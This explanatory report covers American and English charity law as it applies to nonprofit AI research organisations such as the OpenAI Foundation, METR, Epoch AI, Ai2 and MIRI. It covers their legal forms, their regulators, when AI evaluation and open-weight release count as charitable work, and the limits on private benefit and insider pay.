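# Governance rules for nonprofit and charitable AI research organisations: independence, conflicts of interest and private benefit

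## Charities, nonprofits and who supervises them

Some organisations that build, study or test advanced artificial intelligence are nonprofits, which have no owners. Most of these are also charities, which the law requires to pursue purposes that benefit the public. In return, they pay little or no income tax, and their donors can usually deduct gifts from their taxable income. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company behind ChatGPT, is a charity. So are METR and Transluce, two groups that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the Allen Institute for AI, which builds models and gives them away.

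Charity law forbids nonprofit and charitable AI research organisations to serve private interests and requires their directors to be loyal to the organisation and its purpose. Governance norms, which are part law and part good practice, add that a board should have independent members and manage conflicts of interest, where a person's other interests or duties could sway a decision made for the organisation. How far these rules bind a particular organisation depends on its legal form. The names of these forms are confusing, and one has opposite meanings in two American states.

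### The legal forms

In the United States, "nonprofit" is a term of state corporate law. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, uses it for organisations that do not set out to make a profit and typically issue no stock. Many nonprofits are not charities, which must benefit a significant part of the community. In California, for example, trade associations and private clubs are usually "mutual benefit corporations". The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* does not count these as charities because they exist for their own members.

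For most purposes in the United States, a charity is an organisation exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), has this status, according to its *Our Funding*. An organisation that incorporates as a nonprofit must still apply to the IRS for the exemption. A charity has obligations even without the exemption. In California, for example, directors of a charitable corporation that fails to qualify can still be held accountable for its assets.

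The tax code sorts every 501(c)(3) organisation into one of two classes, public charity or private foundation. According to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*, a public charity generally gets more of its support from the public or government, while a private foundation typically gets its money from a few sources and is controlled by a family or small group. The IRS presumes that a charity is a private foundation, which faces stricter rules, unless the charity shows otherwise. Some organisations, such as schools and hospitals, qualify as public charities because of the type of institution they are. Others qualify through their sources of income, which can be substantial grants from government, the public and other public charities, or a combination of contributions, membership fees and receipts from charitable work.

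Unlike a public charity, a private foundation pays tax on its net investment income and faces additional rules. The IRS lists strict restrictions on self-dealing (transactions between the foundation and its insiders), a required annual distribution of income, and limits on holdings in businesses. The IRS's reason for these rules is that private foundations are less open to public scrutiny. Having the word "foundation" in its name does not make an organisation a private foundation.

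MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, is a public charity, according to its *Financial Transparency*. The nearest AI example of a private foundation is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It filed Form 990, the ordinary charity return, for 2021 and 2022, and Form 990-PF, the private foundation return, for 2023 and 2024, according to *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, ProPublica's compilation of its tax filings. A public charity can become a private foundation without changing its work. A new public charity keeps its status for its first five years whatever its sources of support. After that, a charity that relies on the public support test becomes a private foundation if it fails the test two years running.

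That test matters in this field because many organisations are young and depend on one large funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million from a single grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, between June 2022 and October 2026, and roughly $2 million from all the other donors whose amounts it gives. Relying on one funder does not by itself decide a charity's class, because grants from government and from other public charities count in its favour. The label "public charity" is therefore a poor guide to how many funders an organisation has.

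A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. The leading example is OpenAI Group PBC, which took that form in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, known as the recapitalisation. The restructuring left OpenAI's original nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace any of them at any time.

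"Public benefit corporation" (PBC) means different things in California and Delaware. In California, it is a nonprofit formed for public or charitable purposes, and most registered Californian nonprofit corporations take this form. California calls the for-profit kind a "benefit corporation", while Delaware calls it a "public benefit corporation". OpenAI Group is a Delaware PBC and not a charity, but a reader who looks up its legal form in a Californian handbook could wrongly conclude that it is one. This report uses "PBC" only for the for-profit kind.

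### What a charity may do with its money

The nondistribution constraint separates a charity from a company. A nonprofit may charge for its services, earn a surplus and carry it over from year to year, but it may not pay that surplus out to the people who control it.

An imaginary charity that tests AI models receives $2 million in donations in one year and charges governments and companies $3 million for evaluations. It spends $3 million on salaries and $1 million on computing and rent, which leaves a surplus of $1 million. A company with the same accounts could distribute that surplus to its shareholders. The charity can save it for a lean year, hire more staff, buy more computing or grant it to another charity with a similar purpose. It cannot pay its founder or directors a dividend, or disguise one as a bonus. Reasonable salaries are lawful because they pay for work.

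If the board no longer wants to continue the project, it may dissolve the charity but cannot take the money back. In California, the assets are permanently dedicated to charitable purposes and must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar aims when the charity dissolves.

The tax treatment of a charity's fees also depends on whether the work that earns them furthers its charitable purpose. If an AI safety charity rented its idle computers to a film studio, the IRS would probably treat the rent as unrelated business income. The charity might owe tax on it even if it spent every dollar on safety research. If such business grew large relative to its charitable work, the charity would risk losing its tax exemption.

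Real organisations behave much like the imaginary one. Epoch AI has done paid work for clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge, to avoid accidentally subsidising its clients, and says it puts any profit back into its mission. Ai2 had a surplus of less than $13,000 in 2023, on revenue of $110.9 million, and about $60 million in 2024, when it took in $205.8 million and spent $145.4 million. In 2024 it paid Ali Farhadi, then its chief executive, about $2.1 million, and paid seven other directors nothing. None of these figures is improper on its face. Separate rules govern whether a particular salary is reasonable.

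Because of this constraint, a charity cannot sell shares that offer investors a return, which makes it hard to raise the money needed to build the largest AI models. When Farhadi left Ai2 in 2026, its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to weigh whether philanthropic money was best spent on trying to keep pace. OpenAI dealt with the same problem by putting the work into a company that can sell shares, and it lists raising capital among the reasons for its present structure.

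Under that solution, only the OpenAI Foundation must devote everything it receives from its shares to its charitable purpose, while the other shareholders may keep their gains. When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, argued in remarks quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* that the company's success raises the value of the stake that pays for the philanthropy. That argument is sound but incomplete, because the stake also gives the charity a very large financial interest in the company it is supposed to control.

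### The AI organisations concerned

The table sets out the main kinds of organisation and includes two organisations not yet mentioned. The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small group in Berkeley, California, that became known for mathematical work on how to keep advanced AI under human control.

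| Organisation | Legal form | Main income | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | US charity that controls a PBC | Relies on its shares in OpenAI Group (26% in October 2025) | Appoints the company's board; funds work on disease, AI resilience and civil society |
| METR | US charity | Donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Tests AI agents and assesses whether developers could lose control of them |
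| Transluce | US charity | Seeks donations | Builds tools for examining AI models and investigates their behaviour |
| Epoch AI | US charity | Mostly grants and donations, with some paid research | Benchmarks, data and forecasts about AI |
| Ai2 | US charity; filed as a private foundation for 2024 | Contributions (99% of revenue in 2024) | Builds open AI models and scientific tools |
| Alan Turing Institute | Charity registered in England and Wales | Mainly public research funding (as of 2025) | National institute for data science and AI |
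| MIRI | US charity | Donations (as of 2025) | Theory at first; since 2024 mainly policy work and public communication |

Several of these entries have changed in the past few years. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. METR started as a project inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. It has since grown quickly, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014, and an Allen entity called the Fund for Science and Technology remains a major funder. Ai2 also has a five-year, $152 million project backed by the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia.

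A column headed "main income" leaves out support in kind. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses significant quantities of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. Transluce, which has also sought donations through the funding site Manifund, described a similar arrangement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026). Its staff are to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's own safety tests. OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing, equipment and desks. Free access is financially valuable to an organisation whose largest costs may include access to models.

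### The supervisors

No single office supervises charities in the United States. The IRS controls the tax exemption, and four kinds of conduct can endanger it: benefit to private persons, lobbying beyond a certain amount, any involvement in a political campaign, and too much unrelated business. The IRS also collects annual returns, which is how outsiders know what Ai2 paid its chief executive. Anyone may ask a charity for its three most recent returns, and a charity that fails to file a required return for three consecutive years loses its exemption. However, a public charity does not have to disclose its donors to the public, so the donor lists that METR and Epoch AI publish go further than federal tax law requires of such a charity.

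State attorneys general protect charities' assets. In California, section 12598 of the Government Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and for protecting the assets of charitable corporations. According to the California Attorney General's *Charities*, the office has a registry that collects annual financial reports from most charities that operate or raise funds in the state, and a team of lawyers that investigates and sues those that misuse their assets. When the state compiled its guide, about 135,000 charitable organisations were on the register, with reported revenue of more than $236 billion in 2017.

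Suppose the directors of the imaginary testing charity sold its software to their own company for one dollar. The IRS could penalise the deal through the tax system or withdraw the exemption, but neither would return the software. The attorney general could sue to recover it. OpenAI's recapitalisation raised the question of what would become of assets already committed to a charitable purpose, which is why OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, before completing the deal.

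A PBC has no comparable supervisor. Its shareholders hold it to account, and the attorneys general oversee OpenAI Group mainly through the charity that controls it and the terms they negotiated with OpenAI.

In England and Wales, the Charity Commission does much of the work that is divided between different bodies in the United States. It is a government department not headed by a minister, and it registers and regulates charities, while the tax authority handles their tax reliefs. As in the United States, incorporation and charitable status are separate. MATS, for instance, runs its British arm through a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. Many English charities use this form, but using it does not make a company a charity.

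The Commission can also intervene in how a charity is run. It recently appointed interim managers to a community transport charity in the Wirral, in north-west England, during a statutory inquiry, its term for a formal investigation. If an inquiry finds serious mismanagement, the Commission can freeze the charity's assets, according to Civil Society's *Charity Commission*. The IRS cannot appoint managers at an American charity, and a state attorney general who wants new people in charge usually has to persuade a court.

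## When AI research counts as a charitable activity

An organisation needs a charitable purpose to be a charity, and research does not automatically provide one. Drug companies and chipmakers do much useful research without being charities. Under both American and English law, whether research is charitable therefore depends on who benefits from it and what happens to the results. Neither test mentions AI, and the American one has applied since 1961.

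### The American test

The American rules are in Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019). A charity must operate "exclusively" for one or more exempt purposes, which include charitable, scientific and educational purposes and testing for public safety. An organisation meets this requirement if it works primarily towards such a purpose and no more than an insubstantial part of its activity serves non-exempt purposes. One exempt purpose is enough, so a laboratory that qualifies as scientific does not also have to relieve poverty or teach students.

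Paragraph (d)(5) deals with scientific research, which may be basic or applied. It excludes activities that businesses ordinarily carry on as part of their commercial operations, such as "the ordinary testing or inspection of materials or products". The research must also be in the public interest, which an organisation can show in any of three ways:

- It makes the results, including any patents, copyrights, processes or formulae, available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis.
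- It does the research for the United States government, or for a state or local government.
- It directs the research toward benefiting the public. The regulation's examples include research published in a form open to the interested public, the search for a cure for a disease, and research that helps an area to attract or keep industry.

An organisation does not qualify as scientific if it does research only for its creators, unless they are charities. It also does not qualify if it keeps control of more than an insubstantial portion of its patents, copyrights, processes or formulae without making them available to the public. A narrow exception covers an invention that can reach the public only through an exclusive licence.

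The regulation defines neither "scientific" nor "research", as the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* points out. Much of the detail comes from revenue rulings, in which the IRS publishes its view of how the law applies to a set of facts, though courts can disagree with them. The IRS's letters to individual applicants also show its reasoning, but the tax code bars citing them as precedent.

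### Testing for manufacturers and research for sponsors

The IRS ruling that matters most for AI evaluators is *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), which refused tax exemption to a nonprofit that ran clinical tests for pharmaceutical companies. The companies needed the results to get their drugs approved, chose the drugs to be tested, and provided all of the nonprofit's income. Journals were free to publish the results, but the IRS still considered clinical testing an ordinary part of a drug company's business, however skilled the testers. It also decided that this was not testing for public safety, because a drug not yet on the market is not a consumer product.

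Ten years later, in *Rev. Rul. 78-426* (1978), the IRS took the same view of a nonprofit that certified the safety of cargo containers. The certificates mainly helped manufacturers and shippers to trade, and the standards protected mostly the workers who handled the containers. The IRS contrasted this nonprofit with an exempt organisation that set safety standards for pleasure-boat products, which ordinary consumers buy.

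Courts have read the exclusion for ordinary testing more narrowly. In *Midwest Research Institute v. United States* (1983), the government wanted to tax a nonprofit's income from 1,218 projects, which made up nearly all of its work for private sponsors over nine years. Judge Sachs of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri ruled for the institute with minor exceptions. He took "ordinary testing" to mean repetitive work, done by staff without much scientific training, to check whether an item meets its specifications. That definition does not cover testing a scientific hypothesis.

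The US Tax Court also sided with a tester in *Indiana Crop Improvement Association v. Commissioner*. The association certified crop seed under authority that Purdue University had delegated to it under state law. The court held that this was not ordinary testing, and distinguished the drug and container rulings because those testers had no such government role. It did not decide whether those rulings were correct.

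Research that exists to serve an industry is not charitable, even if all the results are published. In *Rev. Rul. 69-632* (1969), the IRS considered an association that paid universities and institutes to find new uses for its members' products. The association published the results and licensed its patents without royalties to any applicant that met its quality standards. The IRS still refused it charitable status because the members chose the projects to increase their own sales. It qualified instead as a business league under section 501(c)(6), which is exempt from tax but is not a charity. The IRS relied on this ruling in *Determination Letter 202514008* (2025), when it refused charitable status to a coalition working on blockchain standards. A research fund that AI developers set up and steered would face the same objection.

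The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) covers an already exempt organisation that does contract research for companies. Even if the sponsor owns the patents, the research counts as being in the public interest if the organisation publishes substantially all of the useful results promptly, waiting only as long as a diligent sponsor needs to secure its rights. If the organisation withholds the results or delays them further because the sponsor wants secrecy for business reasons, the project is an unrelated business and the income is usually taxed.

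The IRS has come closest to ruling on AI research in *Determination Letter 202422013* (2024), which denied tax-exempt status to an organisation that ran AI programming competitions. Anyone could enter for free, but a for-profit platform hosted the contests, its parent company put up most of the prize money, and sponsors got access to potential recruits. The IRS concluded that the supposed research was "primarily for the sake of business" and benefited the whole AI industry.

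Part of that reasoning is weak. The IRS objected that the competition code was not shared with the public, although it had recorded that the organisation open-sourced the competition software and that entrants could choose an open-source licence for their own code. The applicant did not protest, so the argument was never tested on appeal. The letter settles little, but it is a warning to organisations that run AI benchmarks and contests with company money.

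### The English test

The leading English case is *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982), in which Amnesty International sought charitable status for a trust it had set up. Mr Justice Slade said that research is charitable if the subject is useful to study, the researchers mean to disseminate what they learn, and the work benefits the public or a sufficiently important section of it. Amnesty's trust did not qualify because some of its main purposes were political, including changing the law. However, the judge accepted that research into the observance of human rights could be charitable if the trust disseminated the results.

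English courts otherwise look favourably on research. One of the opinions in the House of Lords' *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* treats scientific research institutes as generally charitable. It also matters little that businesses profit from the results. In *Incorporated Council of Law Reporting For England And Wales v Attorney-General* (1971), the Court of Appeal held that a publisher of law reports was a charity even though it sold subscriptions, largely to lawyers. Lord Justice Russell rejected the argument that its purpose was to supply lawyers with the tools of their trade.

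English law is more permissive than American law about commercial use but stricter about secrecy. It makes dissemination part of the test for charitable research, whereas an American organisation can in principle show a public interest without publishing.

### Evaluating a company's model before release

A month before launching a model, a developer might ask a charity to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. This case is uncomfortably close to the one in the drug-testing ruling. The developer chooses the product, uses the results to decide whether to release it, and would probably have to do the testing itself if no outsider did. Under the IRS's reasoning about unapproved drugs, a model that nobody can buy yet is not a consumer product. The two cases are even closer if the developer pays for the test or needs it to satisfy a regulator.

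This kind of testing is seldom routine, because there is no agreed specification for a safe model and evaluators often have to invent the test. They are investigating a hypothesis about what the model can do, which is research under Judge Sachs's reading. If they publish their methods and findings, they also have a good claim to be working in the public interest.

It also matters who funds the research and who controls it. The drug tester got all its income from manufacturers, who also chose what it tested. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its work is hard to describe as a service that developers buy, although its use of free tokens weakens this point a little. An evaluator that chooses its own questions and can publish unwelcome answers has a better claim to be charitable than one that works to a developer's order.

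Under the regulation, research for an American agency is in the public interest without any further condition. The Indiana seed case also supports treating testing under delegated public authority as charitable. But the regulation does not mention foreign governments, so METR could not rely on this rule for its contract with the European AI Office. It would have to show that it published the research or benefited the public in some other way.

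An evaluator could also claim to be testing for public safety. A released chatbot has more in common with equipment for pleasure boats than with a cargo container, because ordinary people use it. But this is a poor fallback for a charity that lives on donations, because under the tax code donors can deduct gifts to scientific and educational organisations but not to those that qualify only by testing for public safety.

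The law is fairly clear in extreme cases. A donor-funded study of dangerous capabilities that publishes its methods and results should qualify as charitable, while running a standard set of tests for a fee and giving the results only to the developer should not. If the hypothetical testing charity in the previous section earned most of its income from companies buying confidential tests, the IRS could challenge its tax exemption as well as tax the fees.

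No published ruling covers the common arrangement in which a charity tests an unreleased model for free and the developer can ask it to leave some things out of its report. The best guide is the 1976 ruling on sponsored research. A short delay in publication to protect intellectual property would probably be acceptable, but suppressing a finding because it might hurt sales would not. Withholding details of how to make a model give instructions for making a nerve agent is different because the purpose is to protect the public.

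### Research kept secret because it may be dangerous

MIRI went much further for the same reason. In 2018 it adopted a policy of nondisclosure by default, under which its researchers kept new results inside the organisation unless they explicitly decided to release them. MIRI feared that some of its work on making advanced AI safe could also help others build dangerous systems sooner.

The text of the American regulation poses a problem for such a policy, because it disqualifies a scientific organisation that keeps most of its processes or formulae to itself and makes no exception for dangerous ones. An unpublished method of training AI is plausibly a "process", though a mathematical theorem may not be. In its *Determination Letter 202242010* (2022), the IRS turned down an agricultural research facility partly because private companies could keep their results confidential.

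There is also the practical objection that if a charity publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its research is valuable, or even whether it is doing any. Donors may be willing to trust the charity anyway, but it is less obvious that taxpayers should.

However, the IRS rulings against secrecy concerned organisations that kept research secret to suit a sponsor's business, and MIRI was not protecting anyone's product. The regulation also counts searching for a cure for a disease as a public benefit, without mentioning publication. Judge Sachs held in the Midwest case that an organisation need not publish if it relies on one of the regulation's examples other than publication, since those examples would otherwise be redundant. A safety laboratory could argue that preventing a catastrophe is as much a public benefit as curing a disease, and that publishing its research would defeat that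 purpose.

That argument is reasonable, but no court or published revenue ruling has accepted it for AI. It is stronger for an organisation that publishes what it safely can and passes the rest to a government agency or others who can use it. If an organisation keeps its findings to itself, the argument is weak, because the public benefits only if the organisation uses them well.

In England the problem of secrecy is harder to avoid. Delaying a report or removing dangerous details from it may be compatible with an intention to disseminate the research, but keeping it secret permanently is not. A secretive laboratory would do better to claim a different charitable purpose, such as saving lives, and would then have to show how its secret research serves that purpose.

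MIRI largely no longer has this problem, because its present work on policy and public communication would be pointless if kept secret. The limits on political activity now matter more to it. An American charity may advocate a position as education if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for people to reach their own conclusions. It loses its charitable status if its main objective can be attained only through legislation and it campaigns for that objective rather than only doing nonpartisan research. MIRI publicly argues for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, so it has to be careful how it does so. In England, such a purpose could face the same difficulty as Amnesty's trust.

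### Releasing open model weights

Ai2 gives away the weights of its models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and adapt it, and companies can use them in their products. The IRS has repeatedly refused to treat free software as a charitable activity, even though giving everyone the results of expensive research for free seems charitable.

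In the best-known refusal, the IRS (2014) rejected the Yorba Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit that wrote open-source photo, audio and video software. Yorba's licences let anyone use the software for any purpose, including commercial ones, and the IRS treated this as a substantial non-exempt purpose in itself. Yorba could not show that its users were poor or otherwise in need of charity. The IRS also refused to count software as a public work. It traced the public works category to an English statute of 1601 that mentions bridges and highways, and said it found no authority for treating the whole world as a community.

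The IRS's reasoning about science is the most important part of the Yorba decision for AI. The IRS found that Yorba was making finished products and tested them to fix bugs, not to check hypotheses. It compared releasing the source code to releasing a commercial product, not to publishing research.

Digital rights advocates at EFF thought the decision rested on a fundamental misunderstanding of open-source software. The IRS had approved several open-source organisations in the 1990s and the Mozilla Foundation in 2003, but began refusing such applications in about 2012, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon's *IRS Continues to Close Open Source Software Out of Tax Exempt Universe*. In its *Determination Letter 202530014* (2025), the IRS again held that writing software for anyone to use for any purpose is a substantial non-exempt purpose. That decision prompted a Bloomberg Tax article,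 *Open-Source Coders Who Benefit the Public Should Be Tax-Exempt* (2025), which urged the agency to recognise open-source software as charitable when it serves education, civic life or public infrastructure. The IRS has since refused a maker of tools for getting around internet censorship, in its *Determination Letter 202550032* (2025), and another software organisation, in *PLR 202607023* (2026).

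None of these letters is a legal precedent, and the one to Yorba was only a proposed refusal, which Yorba could have protested. But a new organisation whose main activity was refining a chatbot and giving it away should still expect a refusal, because the model would compete with commercial products and its makers would not know who would use it or why.

A research laboratory has a better case. Ai2 publishes papers, training data and code along with its models, so that other scientists can study how training choices affect a model's behaviour. The weights are then a result of the research, and the regulation expressly favours making results available to everyone. Commercial use should not matter much either, because if a company can sponsor charitable research and own the resulting patents, companies in general should presumably be able to benefit from results that are free to all. The IRS's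 objection that the public is not a "charitable class" also seems not to apply here, because the regulation requires scientific research to serve the public, not the poor.

A licence that banned commercial use would answer part of the Yorba objection, but one that shut out particular companies might no longer be "nondiscriminatory". An organisation that does real research is probably safer keeping the licence open and documenting the scientific questions that each model helps to answer. This would be easier under English law. If law reports can be charitable even though practising lawyers use them to earn a living, open weights should not be disqualified just because software companies use them.

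### Closed research funded by product sales

The hardest of the AI cases to defend as charitable is one in which a charity trains a large model, keeps the weights and methods secret, sells access to the model, and spends all the proceeds on more research.

The charity in this example would have to show that the sales themselves advance science. Putting the proceeds to good use is not enough, just as it is not enough for the charity that rents out its idle computers. American charities could once avoid tax on a business by spending its profits on their charitable work, and New York University owned a spaghetti factory on that basis, but Congress changed the law.

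A charity could try to argue that selling access to its invention furthers its exempt purpose. The regulation allows a charity to run even a large business if the business furthers that purpose, and the Midwest Research Institute sold research for decades without losing its exemption. The charity might say that it learns things from millions of users that it could not learn in a laboratory, and that selling access to everyone on equal terms makes its invention available to the public.

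But the regulation requires a scientific organisation to make its processes and formulae available, and a customer who pays to use a model does not get those. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-1* (1965) similarly refused exemption to an organisation that funded the development of commercial machinery and kept all the rights. English law does not avoid this problem, because the law reporting council sold publications that contained the knowledge itself, whereas a company that sells answers from a secret model is not disseminating its research.

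A charity can publish safety research and run a separate, taxed product business to help fund it, as long as the business does not become its primary purpose. With a frontier model, computing costs and customer revenue would quickly dwarf the published research. A charity that wants to fund its work this way therefore has good reason to put the product into a taxable company, as OpenAI did, apart from the need to raise capital.

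## Limits on private benefit and on pay

A charity that does genuine research can still lose its tax exemption if too much of the benefit goes to private persons. American law forbids any private inurement, which happens when a charity's income or assets pass to its insiders other than as fair payment. Inurement is one kind of private benefit. The law allows other kinds, whether they go to insiders or outsiders, only if they are incidental to the charity's public purpose.

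According to the IRS's *Disqualifying and Non-Exempt Activities, Inurement and Private Benefit* (2025), a guide for its own examiners, the ban on inurement dates from a tariff act of 1909 and is part of the tax code. The code does not mention private benefit, but courts and the IRS derive a limit on it from the requirement that a charity operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes. The IRS weighs private benefit against the public benefit of the charity's work, whereas it applies the ban on inurement however good that work is.

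### Payments to insiders

The John Marshall Law School lost its tax exemption because it gave personal benefits to the family that ran it. The Court of Claims upheld the IRS's revocation in 1981. Tax Notes (1997) reproduces the court's list of these benefits, which includes cars, hockey tickets, a health spa membership, home repairs, golfing equipment and interest-free loans. The officers tried to defend them as part of their pay. The school regained its exemption in 1993, after it had appointed a majority of unrelated trustees, given an independent board control of the family's pay, and barred trustees from voting on their own pay.

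Insiders may still do business with their charity. They can draw a reasonable salary, sell it things at market value, and even borrow from it at commercial rates against good security. If the founder of an AI laboratory owns a company that rents out computers, the laboratory can rent them at the market price. If it pays double, the extra is inurement. According to the IRS, the test is whether the people in charge protected the charity's interests at every stage and dealt with the insider as they would with a stranger, not whether the laboratory did well out of the project.

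The harder problem is deciding who is an insider. In *United Cancer Council Inc. v. Comm*, Judge Posner (1999) considered whether an outside contractor could become one by getting a very good deal. The charity was close to bankruptcy in 1984, with an annual budget of $35,000, when it hired the fundraising company Watson & Hughey. The company agreed to advance the costs of a mail campaign. In return, it became the charity's only fundraiser for five years and co-owner of the donor list, which the charity could not sell or lease. The company sent 80 million letters, which raised $28.8 million. Of that, $26.5 million went to expenses and $2.3 million to services for cancer patients and research.

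The IRS revoked the charity's exemption retroactively to the date of the contract. The Tax Court upheld the revocation on the ground that Watson & Hughey had in effect become an insider. The IRS pointed out that the company had financed the charity much as a founder would, that the charity had no other fundraiser to turn to, and that about 90% of the donations had gone to the company.

The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reversed. Posner agreed that the test "looks to the reality of control" and not to job titles, so a fundraiser could in principle be an insider. But nobody on the charity's unpaid board had any tie to Watson & Hughey, and the IRS conceded that the two sides had negotiated at arm's length. The charity had made a bad bargain because it was desperate. When the contract ended, it hired a different fundraiser, which it could hardly have done if Watson & Hughey had controlled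 it.

Posner also worried about the effect of the IRS's theory on other charities. New and small charities usually get the worst terms from suppliers, and none of them could be sure of keeping its exemption if the IRS could revoke it over a one-sided contract. Young AI charities are in the same position. A cloud company does not become an insider merely because an evaluator depends on it for computing and pays it high prices.

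The IRS also argued that the charity had operated for the private benefit of Watson & Hughey, and Posner sent that question back to the Tax Court. Hinting at how the court might rule, he wrote that if a careless board had paid the company twice what the company would have accepted, about $13 million of the expenses would have amounted to a gift. The parties settled before the Tax Court could decide.

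### Benefits to outsiders

The leading case on private benefit, the U.S. Tax Court's *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), concerns a school for campaign workers. The general counsel of the National Republican Congressional Committee, the party's organisation in the House of Representatives, incorporated the Academy in 1986. The Academy described itself as an "outgrowth" of the committee's training programme. The committee gave it furniture and computers, and two of the Academy's three initial directors held positions in national Republican bodies. The Academy's money came from the National Republican Congressional Trust, according to Quimbee's summary of the case.

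The Academy was a school with a regular curriculum, a faculty and full-time students. It did not train candidates or take part in campaigns. It did not ask applicants which party they supported, although their references often made it obvious. It took no formal responsibility for finding its graduates jobs, but it sent their résumés to campaigns that asked, and its newsletter offered help to graduates whose candidates had lost their primaries. At least 15 of them found new positions. According to another summary, LexPlug's *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner*, some of the teaching was partisan, and 85 of the 120 graduates in 1986 went to work on about 98 campaigns, mostly Republican ones.

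The Academy argued that helping Republican candidates could not disqualify it from the exemption because they were not insiders. The court disagreed, holding that a charity can serve a private interest by benefiting people who have no control over it. The students benefited directly from the training, and the campaigns benefited indirectly by employing them. The IRS argued that such secondary benefits are incidental if they spread widely, but not if the training is aimed at a particular private interest. The court found that the Academy's training was aimed at Republican candidates and committees. It also put the burden on the Academy to show that these belonged to a charitable class, which the Academy could not do.

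In an earlier ruling, from 1968, the IRS granted tax exemption to a school that taught banking to bank employees. The teaching was much like the Academy's, but any bank employee in the area could join. Megosh, Scollick and colleagues conclude in *Private Benefit Under IRC 501(c)(3)*, a training article for IRS staff, that the Academy would probably have qualified if it had been truly nonpartisan, and that the banking school would not have qualified if it had trained only one bank's employees.

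### What makes a benefit incidental

The IRS asks whether a private benefit is incidental in kind and also in amount.

A benefit is incidental in kind if the charity cannot help the public without conferring it. The standard example is a nonprofit that cleaned a large lake used by the public. The owners of lakefront houses gained from the cleaner water, but nobody could have cleaned the lake without benefiting them. The IRS reached the opposite conclusion about residents who planted trees and picked up litter on a single city block, because the work mainly improved their own properties.

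Any private benefit has to be small compared with the public benefit. A gallery that promoted modern art failed this test because it sold local artists' work and passed on 90% of the price to them. Megosh and colleagues add that the private benefit must be compared with the public benefit of the particular activity, not of everything the charity does. A charity therefore cannot use its other good work to justify a favour to a company.

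A charity can provide a private benefit without paying anyone. One group of classical music lovers recruited sponsors and subscribers for a commercial radio station so that it would keep playing the music. The station did not control the group or receive money from it, and the group's motives seem to have been sincere. The IRS still refused the group a tax exemption because the station would otherwise have had to buy these services. An AI charity that tests or improves only one company's models could face the same objection. Paying fair prices is not a complete defence either. In *est of Hawaii v. Commissioner* (1979), the Tax Court said that a charity could be operating for the benefit of related companies whether or not it overpaid them.

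English law has a similar test. The Charity Commission's guidance treats a personal benefit as incidental if, in both its nature and its amount, it is a necessary result or by-product of carrying out the charity's purpose. This is why the charity that published law reports was allowed to benefit practising lawyers. English law is stricter about which insiders can be paid. An American charity can pay its board members reasonable fees, but an English charity normally cannot pay its trustees, who are the equivalent of board members, unless its governing document, a statute, the Commission or a court allows it. Executives who are not trustees can receive a salary.

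### A charity that trains safety researchers

Several charities train people to work on AI safety, and some of those people then take jobs at the wealthy companies building the most advanced models. This looks a lot like what the Academy did. The table compares the Academy with an imaginary charity that trains 100 researchers a year.

| | American Campaign Academy | Imaginary training charity |
|---|---|---|
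| Origin | Grew out of a party committee's training programme | Independent researchers founded it |
| Board | Two of three initial directors held national party positions | No director works for an AI company |
| Money | A Republican trust | Foundations and individual donors |
| Teaching | Partly partisan | General research methods, with the materials free online |
| Admission | Competitive; references often showed an applicant's party | Competitive; no promise to work for any employer |
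| Help with jobs | Sent résumés to campaigns that asked | Introduces graduates to any employer that asks |
| Where graduates went | 85 of 120 joined about 98 campaigns, mostly Republican | 60 of 100 join three AI companies |

The imaginary charity does worse than the Academy on the last row. The three companies are a much narrower group than a national party's candidates, and each is far richer than a congressional campaign, so they clearly are not a charitable class.

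The graduates' jobs mattered in the Academy's case because they were evidence of the school's purpose. Its founder, directors, funder and curriculum were all tied to the same political party. The hypothetical charity's graduates have a more innocent reason to end up at the same few employers, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and much of the safety work on those models happens inside them. University computer science departments also send many graduates to a handful of large companies, and nobody considers them private recruiting agencies for that reason.

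The charity could also use the argument about the lake. If the public needs safer models, and only the developers can change how they train their models, then the developers must have people who know how to make those changes, and the benefit to the companies is unavoidable.

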